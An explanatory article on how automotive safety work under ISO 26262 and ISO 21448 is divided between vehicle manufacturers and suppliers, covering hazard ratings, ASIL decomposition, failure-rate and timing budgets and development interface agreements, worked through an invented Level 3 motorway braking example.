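# How safety requirements are divided between vehicle manufacturers and suppliers in automated driving

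## Why vehicle safety has to be divided among companies

Many companies contribute to making a car. The manufacturer designs the vehicle as a whole, assembles it and sells it under its own name, but it buys much of the electronics and software. A Tier 1 supplier delivers a whole system to the manufacturer, such as a brake system or a camera with its software. A Tier 2 supplier delivers part of such a system to a Tier 1 supplier, and many chip makers and software vendors are Tier 2 suppliers. A company's tier depends on the particular deal, so one chip maker can be Tier 2 for a car's camera and Tier 1 for its central computer.

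ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the main automotive safety standard, uses a simpler pair of roles, customer and supplier. In "distributed development", the two divide responsibility for the development work. They record who does what in a development interface agreement.

For most of the car's history, a human driver coordinated the systems that manufacturers bought from suppliers. A supplier could build brakes to a clear specification, and the driver decided when to use them. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which its developers designed it. An error in one company's part can then pass through other companies' parts and cause a dangerous manoeuvre.

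An invented example will make this concrete. A manufacturer is developing an automated driving function for motorways, for speeds up to 130 km/h. While the function is on, the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must take over when the car asks, which makes it Level 3 on the usual scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Four suppliers deliver the main parts:

- The camera supplier delivers a front camera and the software that recognises vehicles and lane markings in its pictures.
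- The radar supplier delivers a sensor that measures the distance and speed of objects ahead.
- The computer supplier delivers the central computer, on which the manufacturer's own driving software combines the two sensors' reports and decides what the car should do.
- The brake supplier delivers the system that turns a braking command into force at the wheels.

### From a hazard to a safety goal

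The standard behind most of this work is ISO 26262, which ISO published in 2011 and revised in 2018. Its subject is functional safety: the absence of unreasonable risk from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. (Some risk always remains. The aim is to bring it down to a level that society accepts.)

In the standard, the *item* is the system, or combination of systems, that implements a vehicle-level function. In the example, it is the whole motorway function. An *element* is any part of the item, from the complete camera down to a single chip or a piece of software. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm caused by the item malfunctioning, and engineers describe it by what the vehicle does. For example, "the car does not brake for slower traffic ahead" is a hazard, while "the camera sends no picture" is a failure of an element.

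The analysis starts in the concept phase, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers. In this phase, engineers define the item, carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and draw up a first safety concept. Real HARAs are usually confidential, but the US road safety agency NHTSA paid for a public one. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) took 24 functions of a generic lane-centering system and applied seven guidewords to each, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". They found 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard. After they merged these results with those of a second method, only five distinct hazards remained, because many different malfunctions lead to the same hazard on the road.

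The analysts then rate each hazard, in each relevant driving situation, on three scales.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
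| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

A lookup table in the standard converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. When all three classes are 1 or above, an S + E + C total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, for "quality management", which means the company's ordinary quality processes are enough.

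One hazard in ordinary motorway traffic at 130 km/h is that the car, with the function on, fails to brake or brakes too weakly for slower traffic ahead. Severity is S3 because a collision at that speed can kill. Exposure is E4 because a motorway function operates in this situation much of the time. Becker and colleagues also chose E4 for high-speed driving on a divided highway, which they put at more than 10 per cent of operating time. Controllability is C3 because the person in the driver's seat may be looking at a phone. The ratings add up to 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D.

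The analysts derive a *safety goal*, the top-level safety requirement, from the hazard. In this example, the goal could be "Prevent insufficient braking for traffic ahead while the function is on (ASIL D)." When a hazard has different ratings in different situations, the analysts give the goal the strictest one.

The result depends heavily on the driver. If the same car had only a driver assistance function and an attentive driver could easily brake in time, controllability would fall to C1, the sum to 8 and the level to ASIL B. In the lane-centering study, four of the five hazards were rated ASIL B with an engaged driver and ASIL D for Levels 3 to 5. The fifth, steering too far, was rated ASIL D even with an attentive driver. These ratings are partly a matter of judgement. The study's analysts found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability for automated vehicles, particularly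 at Levels 4 and 5, and assumed the worst class there. In the braking example, an analyst who counted only the moments with a stationary queue ahead might choose E3 and arrive at ASIL C.

Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in a given situation, not how often a part fails. This matters for dividing the work because the manufacturer can complete the rating without knowing which supplier's camera it will buy.

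The rating also depends on what else in the vehicle still works. Becker and colleagues give the example of a car that unexpectedly turns or slides sideways. If the item is the brakes, analysts can assume that the driver still has working steering, so the ASIL may be lower. They cannot assume this if the item is the steering, and the same hazard may get a higher ASIL. A phrase like "an ASIL D camera" therefore means little without the safety goal and the vehicle it applies to. Ward (2024), head of functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, complains in the presentation *Developments in ISO 26262* that people use the term too readily without its context.

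### A broken camera and a dazzled one

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. An automated car can also do something dangerous while every part works exactly as its maker built it.

The camera in the example can contribute to the braking hazard in both ways. If a memory fault freezes the picture, the camera keeps sending the same view of an empty road. This malfunction falls under ISO 26262. The camera supplier can add a counter to each picture so the central computer detects when the pictures stop changing and starts a safe reaction.

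Now suppose instead that the sun is low and shines straight into the lens. Nothing has broken, and the counter runs as it should. But the recognition software cannot make out the grey lorry ahead, and the car does not brake. This is a problem of the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, the subject of a separate standard, ISO 21448. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), such hazards come from an insufficient specification or from insufficient performance, and foreseeable misuse by people is also in scope. Faults that ISO 26262 covers are out of scope. (Deliberate attacks belong to a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434.)

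The lorry driver would not notice any difference between the two cases, but the engineers have to handle them differently. When nothing is faulty, a fault detector cannot catch the problem, so they have to improve the lens or the software, add a sensor that copes with glare, or forbid use of the function in such light.

In a second NHTSA study, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied this approach to a generic Level 3 motorway system with a camera and a radar. They listed ten conditions that could impair the camera, including covered lane markings, shadows and low contrast, and six that could impair the radar, including a film of water on the antenna and thin vehicles such as motorcycles. They used a preliminary 2019 version of ISO 21448, which did not yet formally cover systems at Level 3 and above, but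 the 2022 standard covers Levels 1 to 5. They did not assign these hazards an ASIL and considered only whether injury was possible and whether the people involved might fail to prevent it.

Lists of this kind are never complete. Engineers can deal with the dangerous scenarios they know about, but they also have to search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. The experts interviewed for the study thought it unlikely that anyone would find them all. Software that learns from examples makes the search harder. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, note that such software may react unpredictably to new events or inconsistently to nearly identical inputs.

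### The hazard is in the vehicle, the knowledge is with the supplier

The central difficulty is that knowledge about safety is split between the manufacturer and its suppliers. A hazard depends on the vehicle and its surroundings, including its speed, the traffic, the weather, the other systems on board and the person in the driver's seat. The manufacturer knows these things, or is at least in the best position to find them out. The company that made a part knows how that part fails.

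Suppose a car's camera occasionally restarts after a voltage dip and sends no picture for 0.3 seconds. The camera supplier knows about the restarts and can estimate how often they will happen. How dangerous they are depends partly on the car's speed, because in 0.3 seconds it travels 2.5 metres at 30 km/h and almost 11 metres at 130 km/h. It also depends on whether the radar has already detected a lorry ahead, how the driving software handles a missing picture and how hard the car can still brake. The manufacturer has this information and the supplier does not. However, the manufacturer may never learn that the camera restarts, and the supplier may have commercial reasons to keep the details of its design confidential.

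Adding radar does not necessarily solve the problem either. According to the 2020 study by Becker and colleagues, both cameras and radar have trouble telling apart several objects that are close together and move at similar speeds. Each supplier could report this limitation honestly and reasonably assume that the other's sensor would make up for it. Only someone with both reports can see that it might not.

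The lane-centering study gives a rough idea of how much of the danger lies between a vehicle's parts. It lists 1,005 possible causes of unsafe commands, of which 289 are hazardous interactions with other components in the vehicle and 312 are external disturbances, together about 60 per cent. The exact share means little, since it depends on how finely the analysts split their categories. In one example, the hazard comes from the interaction of two systems that could each pass their own supplier's tests. A stability control system brakes a single wheel, which turns the car slightly, and the lane-centering controller steers too far because its calculation leaves out that turn.

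Manufacturers and suppliers have to exchange information in both directions, and more than once, because the manufacturer cannot finish all of its analysis before handing out the results. It can roughly do so for malfunctions at the start, because the item definition in ISO 26262 does not have to name any technology. But a SOTIF analysis requires knowing the types of sensor and, in outline, what the algorithms do. Becker and colleagues add that choosing a specific camera or radar may bring in new limitations, after which the engineers may have to repeat the process. The law also places duties on whoever sells the finished vehicle, whatever the companies agree among themselves.

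### When one computer belongs to everything

The example so far has had fairly clear boundaries, with one box per supplier. Ward points out that ISO 26262 developed around systems of that kind, such as braking and steering, where it was reasonably clear what the item was. Newer vehicles concentrate their software on fewer computers. *AUTOFRAME* (2025), a proposal for integrating software on these vehicles, describes an architecture in which a single control unit runs most or even all of the car's software, and warns that one failure in it could have widespread effects. A survey, *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), describes emergency braking and infotainment running on the same computer.

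Suppose the manufacturer in the example moves the recognition software from the camera to the central computer to save a chip. The software now runs alongside the navigation and the music player. The camera supplier is responsible for software that runs on another company's hardware, under an operating system that may come from a third company. The car's ordinary emergency braking, a separate item with its own safety goals, uses the same camera and computer. It is therefore hard to decide where the motorway function ends, because a boundary around everything connected to it would include the music player, while a narrower one would leave out things that can interfere with it.

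One program can disturb another by accidentally corrupting its data in memory they share, an example given in ISO's 2018 vocabulary. Engineers therefore have to show "freedom from interference", meaning that a failure in one program cannot spread to a program with a stricter safety level. This requirement restricts the design of the whole computer. A single control unit typically holds tens to hundreds of connected software components, according to *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026), and their integrity levels limit which of them may be placed together. It also makes the work harder to divide by contract, because the music player vendor and the camera supplier probably have no agreement with each other, even though the safety of one company's software depends partly on the behaviour of the other's.

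Software updates can also shift the division of responsibility between companies. The manufacturer can change braking or steering software over the air, months after the authorities approved the vehicle. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* argues that ISO 26262, which was designed for functions tied to fixed hardware, has no binding process for renewing the safety claims after such an update.

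The committees are revising both standards. ISO has listed ISO 21448 for revision since October 2025. For the third edition of ISO 26262, DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute, lists "Product development at the item level" as the working title of the part now called "Concept phase". The title alone does not show how the committee will answer the question Ward asked his audience in January 2024: "So what is the 'item' now?" Ward expected the new edition at the end of 2027. A later timetable from the training firm Omnex (2026) puts only the formal draft at the end of 2027, with publication in the second quarter of 2028. Until then, a manufacturer has to define the item's boundary itself, under the 2018 edition, before it can assign any of the work to suppliers.

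## From a vehicle safety goal to a supplier's requirements

After fixing the item's boundary, the manufacturer in the example has a safety goal: "Prevent insufficient braking for traffic ahead while the function is on (ASIL D)." The camera supplier cannot build to this goal because it doesn't specify what the camera must do. The manufacturer's engineers first have to turn it into requirements for cameras, radars, computers and brakes. Under ISO 26262 they do this level by level, and at some point the manufacturer sends the requirements to a supplier as part of an order.

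### The levels of requirement

The first level below the goal is the *functional safety requirement*. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018), a thesis from a project with the truck maker Scania, defines it as safety behaviour that does not depend on how it is implemented. In the example, one such requirement is "Detect slower traffic in the lane in time to brake for it." The manufacturer writes the requirement and assigns it to a block in a diagram, such as "detect traffic ahead", that does not yet correspond to a product.

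The sentence alone is not enough. Frese, Hatebur and Aryus, in *Deriving safety requirements according to ISO 26262 for complex systems*, give a template from Ford's practice. Every requirement has an identifier, a reference to its safety goal, the operating modes in which it applies, its purpose, and a method and pass mark for checking it. A requirement on a safety-related function also needs three more entries:

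- **The ASIL.** A requirement inherits the highest ASIL of all the goals it serves, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. Here that is D.
- **The safe state.** For many older functions, this was simply "off". *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the standard tacitly assumes such a state, and that an automated vehicle has to keep operating after a fault. In the example, the car goes on driving with whatever still works, asks the person in the driver's seat to take over, and brakes to a stop if nobody does.
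- **The fault tolerant time interval.** This is the time from a fault to the earliest moment at which it could cause the hazard if nothing reacted. Suppose the manufacturer's simulations put it at 500 milliseconds for the braking goal. The car covers 18 metres in that time at 130 km/h.

A *technical safety requirement* applies to one component or subsystem, so engineers need at least an outline of the design before they can write one. Manufacturers usually pass requirements to a Tier 1 supplier at this level. The supplier then derives hardware and software requirements from them, and may pass some of those on to a Tier 2 supplier such as a chip maker.

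| Level | In the example | Usual author |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | Prevent insufficient braking for traffic ahead | Manufacturer |
| Functional safety requirement | Detect slower traffic in the lane in time to brake for it | Manufacturer |
| Technical safety requirement | The camera reports the distance to each vehicle ahead, or marks its report invalid within 100 ms of a fault | Manufacturer, with the camera supplier's agreement |
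| Hardware requirement | A second circuit monitors the image chip's clock | Camera supplier |
| Software requirement | The camera tests its image chip every 80 ms | Camera supplier |

The safe state changes as requirements pass from the vehicle to its components. For the car it is a controlled stop, but for the camera it is a report marked "invalid". *A structured and systematic model-based development method for automotive systems* (Beckers, Côté and colleagues, 2016) describes the same change for a three-wheeled vehicle that leans into bends. The vehicle's safe state is "no tilting", while the speed sensor's is a speed signal marked invalid, or no signal at all. Marking the camera's report invalid is safe only if the computer can respond correctly without the camera. The requirement for that response is in a different document, which the camera supplier may never see.

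The manufacturer also leaves some things out on purpose. According to Frese and colleagues, it usually does not specify in detail how a component finds its own faults, how it reacts to them internally or what redundancy it contains, because these depend on the supplier's design. The supplier fills in that part and returns it. (For the manufacturer, this is a convenience as well as a courtesy, since its engineers could seldom specify the inside of a radar.)

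Requirements may also pass between divisions of the manufacturer before they reach the supplier. According to Beckers and colleagues, the division at Ford responsible for a whole system passes requirements to the divisions responsible for components. Each component division combines the requirements from every system that uses its component and sends the result to the supplier. The camera supplier in the example would therefore get a single list covering both the motorway function and ordinary emergency braking.

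### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

If the manufacturer did nothing further, all four suppliers would inherit ASIL D. This would be expensive, and a supplier might not have an ASIL D camera to sell. The standard offers a method for lowering the level that most engineers call *ASIL decomposition*. The engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones, each enough to satisfy the original, and assign them to two sufficiently independent elements. Each new requirement may then have a lower ASIL.

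| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, the two new levels always add up to the old one. The letter in brackets is the level before any split, so B(D) marks a requirement developed to ASIL B as half of an ASIL D requirement. Engineers can split a requirement again without changing the letter in brackets. In a table from the software vendor No Magic, for example, B(D) becomes A(D) + A(D).

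In the example, the manufacturer could split the detection requirement into "the camera detects slower traffic" and "the radar detects slower traffic", each at ASIL B(D). Both suppliers could then develop their sensors to ASIL B. The central computer reads both sensors, so an error there could make the car ignore both of them. Its requirement therefore stays at ASIL D unless the manufacturer finds a second way to command the brakes.

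Cost largely decides which split a company chooses. In *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, Favaro and Piovesan (2011) describe an electric motor that must not start by mistake when the vehicle is above a certain speed. The engineers can add a small programmable chip that cuts the motor off above that speed. The chip costs about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor and takes on the whole of ASIL D, so the main processor drops to QM. A B(D) + B(D) split would need two nearly equal processors with separately designed software, which they call prohibitively expensive. They also consider C(D) + A(D), with A(D) assigned to a simple part that the project had to reuse from an earlier design.

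The cheap solution works there because the extra chip needs only the speed. A chip that simple cannot detect a lorry ahead, so in the braking example both sensors have to perform this harder task, and B(D) + B(D) is the more natural choice.

The two elements have to be independent, meaning that a failure in one does not cause the other to fail and no single cause makes both fail. A camera and a radar from different companies use different physics, but they may still share a fuse, a clock signal or a piece of bought-in software. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), both requirements return to the original level if the elements turn out not to be sufficiently independent. Two suppliers that have spent a year developing to ASIL B could then have to meet ASIL D because of a shared fuse that neither of them chose.

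*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, includes a calculation that shows how much depends on sensors missing objects independently of one another. In its simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the car fails to react about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Supporting the same figure by testing the complete car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops. But if one encounter in 10,000 blinded two sensors at once, for instance through heavy spray, that alone would make the true failure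 rate about ten times as high.

(These are misses by working sensors, so strictly they are a SOTIF matter. Werling and colleagues doubt that ISO 26262 suits perception at all, because it expects engineers to remove every error they find and no perception system detects everything.)

Their example also shows a limit of having only two sensors. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports a lorry, it will seldom miss one, but it will also brake for every false report. Unwanted hard braking on a motorway is a hazard with its own safety goal. If the car waits until both sensors agree, it will seldom brake for a false report, but it will miss any lorry that one sensor fails to detect. With three sensors the majority can decide, which is why Werling and colleagues call two-out-of-three voting "often a suitable compromise".

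### How the split goes wrong

Ward and Crozier (2012), in *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262*, object to the term "ASIL decomposition" and would prefer "requirements decomposition", because engineers split a requirement rather than a level or a piece of equipment. The clause heading in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), "Requirements decomposition with respect to ASIL tailoring", is closer to the term they prefer.

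The name matters because of how people use it. Ward and Crozier, quoted in *Article #299* by the Japanese safety blogger sakurai (2020), describe a question they often hear about an ASIL D goal: "now how can it be decomposed into ASIL B elements?" People who ask this assume the split is possible before anyone has shown that it is. Even though the ratings add up, two ASIL B elements make an ASIL D system only if someone first shows that each can do the whole job and that the two are independent.

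A second post, *Article #303* (sakurai, 2020), retells their example of an invalid split. A car steers with both its front and rear wheels, and an ASIL D requirement says that a steering failure must not leave the car without directional control. The engineers split this into "the front wheels steer as commanded" at C(D) and "the rear wheels steer as commanded" at A(D). The ASILs add up correctly, but the split is invalid because the second requirement does not satisfy the original by itself. If the front wheels jam at full left lock, the rear wheels cannot keep the car on the road. The two pairs of wheels are also not independent, because the same control unit commands both.

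This mistake would be easy to make with the camera and the radar. Suppose the driving software ignores radar reports of stationary objects unless the camera confirms them, to avoid braking for bridges and signposts. The radar then cannot satisfy the requirement on its own for a stationary queue, so the B(D) + B(D) split fails in that case, even if the electronics are fully independent. Neither supplier could discover this, because the rule is in the manufacturer's software.

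D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who took part in developing the standard, found in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that companies applied the method in ways that were sometimes inconsistent with its intent. They suggest this is because manufacturers need to partition a system and specify requirements for their suppliers, and because designers like to build systems from components that already have an ASIL. Part of the pressure to misuse decomposition therefore comes from the division of labour itself, since purchasing departments want an ASIL letter they can put in an order.

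As a remedy, *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019), with Mohan as lead author, proposes decomposing as early as possible, preferably among the functional safety requirements. The standard permits decomposition at every level. If the manufacturer does it early, it can still change the architecture, but it knows less about the parts. For example, a shared fuse would be unlikely to appear in a functional diagram.

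### Ten failures in a billion hours

Decomposition deals mainly with *systematic* failures, such as a design mistake or a bug, which occur in every copy of a product. It does not relax the targets for *random hardware failures*, such as a worn-out chip or a broken solder joint. D'Ambrosio and Debouk make this point, and Favaro and Piovesan list the opposite belief among ten common misconceptions. In the example, the camera supplier may develop to ASIL B, but random failures of its hardware still count towards the ASIL D target.

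The usual unit for this target is the FIT ("failures in time"), which is one failure per billion operating hours. The hardware volume of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) gives reference values of less than 10 FIT for an ASIL D goal and less than 100 FIT for ASIL C and B. These values apply to failures that violate the safety goal, so a failure that the system detects and handles in time does not count. If a million cars each used the motorway function for 300 hours a year, 10 FIT would mean three such failures a year across the fleet. However, ISO says that the values have no absolute significance and are meant for comparing a new design with existing ones.

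The manufacturer has to divide the 10 FIT. One possible budget, with invented numbers, is this:

| Part | Share (FIT) |
|---|---|
| Camera | 2.5 |
| Radar | 1.5 |
| Central computer | 3.0 |
| Brakes | 2.0 |
| Data network | 0.1 |
| Reserve | 0.9 |
| Total | 10.0 |

The budget is cautious in that it counts every undetected failure of the camera or the radar as a violation of the goal, as if the other sensor were not there.

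Each supplier should get one failure-rate target for all the signals its part sends out. An annex of the hardware volume illustrates this with a deliberately exaggerated case in which one system sends 1,000 signals to another and any one of them could cause the hazard. The signals come from the same control unit, and a single fault there can corrupt all of them. If each signal is given a thousandth of the 10 FIT, someone who adds up the signals' failure rates may count that fault a thousand times. The total could even exceed the failure rate of all the hardware in the system. ISO's solution is a single requirement to prevent "one or more incorrect signals", with a single target. The supplier can divide that target internally as it likes, and does not have to show the manufacturer how many chips are involved in producing each signal.

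The company at the bottom of the supply chain often cannot provide the figure its customer wants. In *PMHF Value (in FIT)*, a thread on the chip maker NXP's support forum, a customer asks for a microcontroller's contribution to the PMHF target (the standard's abbreviation for this probabilistic metric). NXP replies that it cannot give one because the value depends on a system and a use that it does not know. It instead supplies the chip's residual and latent failure rates, which the customer uses to calculate the contribution.

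### When a supplier misses its share

Suppose the camera supplier reports 4.5 FIT instead of 2.5. The camera's image chip fails at a rate of 90 FIT, half of these failures could make the camera miss a vehicle, and the camera's self-test catches 90 per cent of that half, leaving 4.5 FIT. (The proportions are those of a microcontroller that accounts for 91 per cent of its system's total in one of ISO's examples.) The whole function now comes to 11.1 FIT, and the reserve is too small to cover the excess.

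The most direct solution is a better self-test, which the camera supplier pays for. If the test caught 95 per cent of faults, 2.25 FIT would remain and the camera would be within its share again.

The manufacturer could also ask the computer supplier to reduce the computer's failure rate from 3.0 to 1.8 FIT, which would bring the total to 9.9 FIT. But that supplier has met its own target and will presumably want money for a stricter one. Alternatively, the computer could compare the camera's reports with the radar's and catch some of the failures that the self-test misses. This moves the work to the manufacturer's own software.

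A third possibility is to drop the cautious assumption and take the design's redundancy into account. If the radar alone is enough, the car loses its view of the traffic only when both sensors have failed. ISO approximates the rate of this double failure by multiplying the two failure rates by each other and by the lifetime, which is 10,000 hours in its example. With 4.5 FIT for the camera and 1.5 for the radar, the result is less than 0.0001 FIT. (Sakurai notes that engineers often forget the lifetime and multiply only the rates, which gives a meaningless number "per hour squared".) On paper, this result solves the budget problem, but the multiplication leaves out failures with a shared cause, and their rate has to be calculated separately.

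The manufacturer might not have to divide the 10 FIT, because the reference values are for items that consist of a single system. When an item consists of several systems, each of which could violate the same goal, clause 9.4.2.3 lets the manufacturer give each system the full target, as long as the total for the item does not grow by more than a factor of ten. ISO mentions existing engine, steering and stability control systems that become part of a new assistance function. If the camera, radar, computer and brakes all count as systems, each gets 10 FIT, the total with the network is 40.1 FIT, and the camera, at 4.5 FIT, is well within its target. This helps suppliers, who can sell the same product into several functions without a new calculation. However, an ASIL D function made up of ten systems may then have a total of 100 FIT, the same as the table's value for a single ASIL C system.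 The standard justifies the targets by comparison with trusted designs, and it is hard to see which trusted design a ten-system function resembles.

Finally, a manufacturer that misses the target can still present a rationale for an assessor to judge. The rationale would identify the largest contributors and discuss field experience and special measures, such as a burn-in test for the chips. Hardware that meets the target should also satisfy a second measure, the *single-point fault metric*. For an ASIL D goal, this metric should reach 99 per cent, which roughly means that no more than 1 per cent of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware may lead straight to a violation. In ISO's worked example for an ASIL C goal, the hardware's failure rate is about 5.5 FIT, far below the target of 100, but its single-point fault metric is 96.5 per cent, short of the required 97.

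### Half a second for everyone

The companies have to share time as well. The 500 milliseconds in the example begin when a fault occurs and end when the car must be braking. For a fault in the camera's image chip, the manufacturer might divide them like this:

- The camera supplier has 100 ms to detect the fault and mark the report invalid.
- The data network has 20 ms to carry the messages.
- The computer supplier has 30 ms to pass the message to the driving software.
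- The manufacturer's driving software has 120 ms to switch to the radar and command the brakes.
- The brake supplier has 170 ms to build up force at the wheels.

This adds up to 440 ms and leaves 60 ms in reserve. The radar has no share of this time, but its supplier still gets a time requirement, because the software can switch over in 120 ms only if a recent radar measurement is already available.

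Each fault has its own chain, so the times, unlike the failure rates, cannot go into one table for the whole car. If the fault is in the brakes, the camera's 100 ms are irrelevant, and the brake supplier's system has to detect the fault and switch to a backup by itself. The manufacturer therefore has to work out the times for every kind of fault and give each supplier the shortest one that results.

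The two budgets also affect each other. The camera supplier could solve its failure-rate problem with a more thorough self-test. Suppose the new test takes 160 ms instead of 80, so that the camera needs 180 ms to report a fault. The chain now takes 520 ms, which is 20 ms over the limit even without any reserve. The manufacturer could save 40 ms by letting its software act after fewer confirming messages, but this would cause more false alarms. Or the brake supplier could start to build up pressure at the first sign of trouble. Either way, improving the camera creates a new requirement for someone else, and only the manufacturer sees both budgets.

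### A method for the interface

ISO 26262 requires the customer and supplier to define their interface, but Beckers and colleagues note that it has no ready-made method for dividing the technical responsibilities, because the standard has to fit many kinds of project. Their paper proposes a seven-step method that begins once the functional safety requirements exist.

| Step | Manufacturer | Supplier |
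|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather technical details | Describes interfaces, constraints and components | Provides interface documents on request |
| 2. Describe the architecture | Assigns functions to components and states where there is redundancy | |
| 3. Specify technical safety requirements | Writes them | Writes them instead in some projects |
| 4. Refine them | Adds decomposition, failure-rate targets and parameter limits | Agrees to the result |
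| 5. Generate documents | Produces a template for each component | Fills in redundancy, fault detection and fault reaction |
| 6. Analyse safety | Analyses the whole system | Analyses the subsystems that it builds alone |
| 7. Review | Reviews the result alone | |

Beckers and colleagues assign most of the work to the manufacturer because only it knows the whole system. The supplier contributes mainly in step 5. A template with fixed fields shows the supplier exactly which details the manufacturer needs, which should reduce discussions and gaps.

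The case study is the leaning three-wheeler, a fictitious vehicle that Ford uses for training. The hazard is that it tilts unintentionally at more than 50 km/h. This hazard is rated S3, E4 and C2, which makes it ASIL C, and the safety goal is to prevent unintended tilting. One functional safety requirement is to calculate a correct tilt angle from the vehicle's speed and steering wheel angle, with "no tilting" as the safe state and a fault tolerant time of 200 ms. This leads to a technical requirement that the speed sensor provide the correct speed within a tolerance or mark it as invalid. The tolerance is a named parameter with a preliminary value, so the engineers can settle the final number later without rewriting the requirement. They check the requirement by holding a review at the supplier, testing the vehicle at all speeds and deliberately inserting faults into the sensor.

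The method divides the failure-rate budget much as the example above does. The manufacturer gives the steering angle sensor, the speed sensor and the tilt actuator an initial share each, runs a fault tree analysis (a diagram that traces a hazard back to combinations of causes) and then adjusts the shares. The method gives less attention to time, and the speed sensor's requirement, as printed, has no time limit of its own, although the tilting function as a whole has only 200 ms.

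Beckers and colleagues also put the requirements into a software model instead of separate Word and Excel files, so that a program can check them for mistakes. The program checks, for example, that each safety goal has at least one component serving it, that a technical requirement has the same ASIL as the functional requirement above it, and that any component serving a goal above ASIL B has a redundancy concept. These checks find omissions and contradictions, but they cannot find a wrong number that has been copied accurately from level to level, or a bad split like the one with the front and rear wheels, because every field is filled in and every ASIL is correct.

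The case study shows little more than that a requirement can be carried through all the steps, and no real supplier took part in it. There is more practical evidence for the older, document-based version. Ford had been developing its templates since 2009 and had used them in more than 30 projects. Beckers and colleagues report good experience with them until the number of projects and the complexity of the features made it tedious to keep the files consistent. Those projects did not use the automatic checks, which were new in the paper. Beckers and colleagues are confident that the checks will achieve the same consistency with less effort, but they do not report how many errors the checks found or how many hours they saved.

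## The agreement that assigns safety work

Ford's method is one company's answer to a question ISO 26262 leaves largely open. The standard's rules for customers and suppliers are in clause 5 of its eighth volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). The clause is less than five pages long, and the main document it calls for is the development interface agreement, or DIA.

### Clause 5 from start to finish

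The clause aims to define how customer and supplier depend on each other during development, allocate responsibilities between them, and identify the documents and other results ("work products") they exchange. The two sides comply with the standard jointly, from the first concept until the last car is scrapped.

These rules apply at every level of the supply chain. A camera supplier that commissions a special image chip needs an agreement with the chip's maker, just as the vehicle manufacturer needs one with the camera supplier. A manufacturer can manage its own divisions in the same way. The rules do not apply to standard parts whose makers take on no responsibility for safety, or to certain off-the-shelf products, including a safety element out of context (SEooC), which its maker develops using assumptions about the vehicle it will be used in.

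To select a supplier, the manufacturer first sends the candidates a request for quotation, and they respond with tenders. According to *DIA und die Schnittstelle zwischen OEM und Lieferant* (Gerstmayr, 2014), a set of slides from the Fraunhofer research organisation, the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 required the request to include a formal request to comply with the standard, a definition and functional specification of the part, and the safety goals or safety requirements for which the supplier is quoting, with their ASILs if available. The manufacturer must then evaluate whether each candidate can develop parts of comparable complexity and ASIL. The evidence may include the candidate's quality management system, past performance and earlier safety assessments. This step produces a selection report.

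It is not obvious how much the manufacturer should reveal in its request for a quotation. Francesco Rossi of the Italian engineering firm ResilTech notes that safety goals alone may be too little, because the possible designs differ widely in cost. A camera supplier that receives only "prevent insufficient braking" cannot tell whether to price an ASIL D camera or one half of a B(D) + B(D) pair. If the manufacturer instead sends a finished safety concept without the goals, the supplier lacks information it needs to calculate failure rates, since only failures that violate a safety goal count.

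The two sides then write the DIA during planning. Annex B of the standard contains a sample, and Gerstmayr reproduces part of it. In the sample, the customer proposes an agreement while it is still choosing a supplier. The supplier replies with its team's qualifications, its internal rules and tools, and preliminary plans. The customer asks about gaps in the team's skills, the supplier revises its answers, and both eventually accept the agreement. Each side also needs its own safety plan, which has to match the DIA.

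During execution, the customer provides its technical safety concept and the relevant parts of the design specifications. The supplier returns questions, contradictions it has found, technical limitations, change requests and updated models of how its part behaves and fails. Some of these can reopen decisions the customer thought were settled. In Rossi's example, a software analysis shows that a planned safety mechanism works less well than expected, so the original safety concept has to change.

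An assessor then examines the supplier's work products and processes and writes a report that recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. According to Gerstmayr, the first edition gave this assessment to the customer for ASIL C and D. Under the 2018 edition, the supplier can also do it internally or hire an outside firm.

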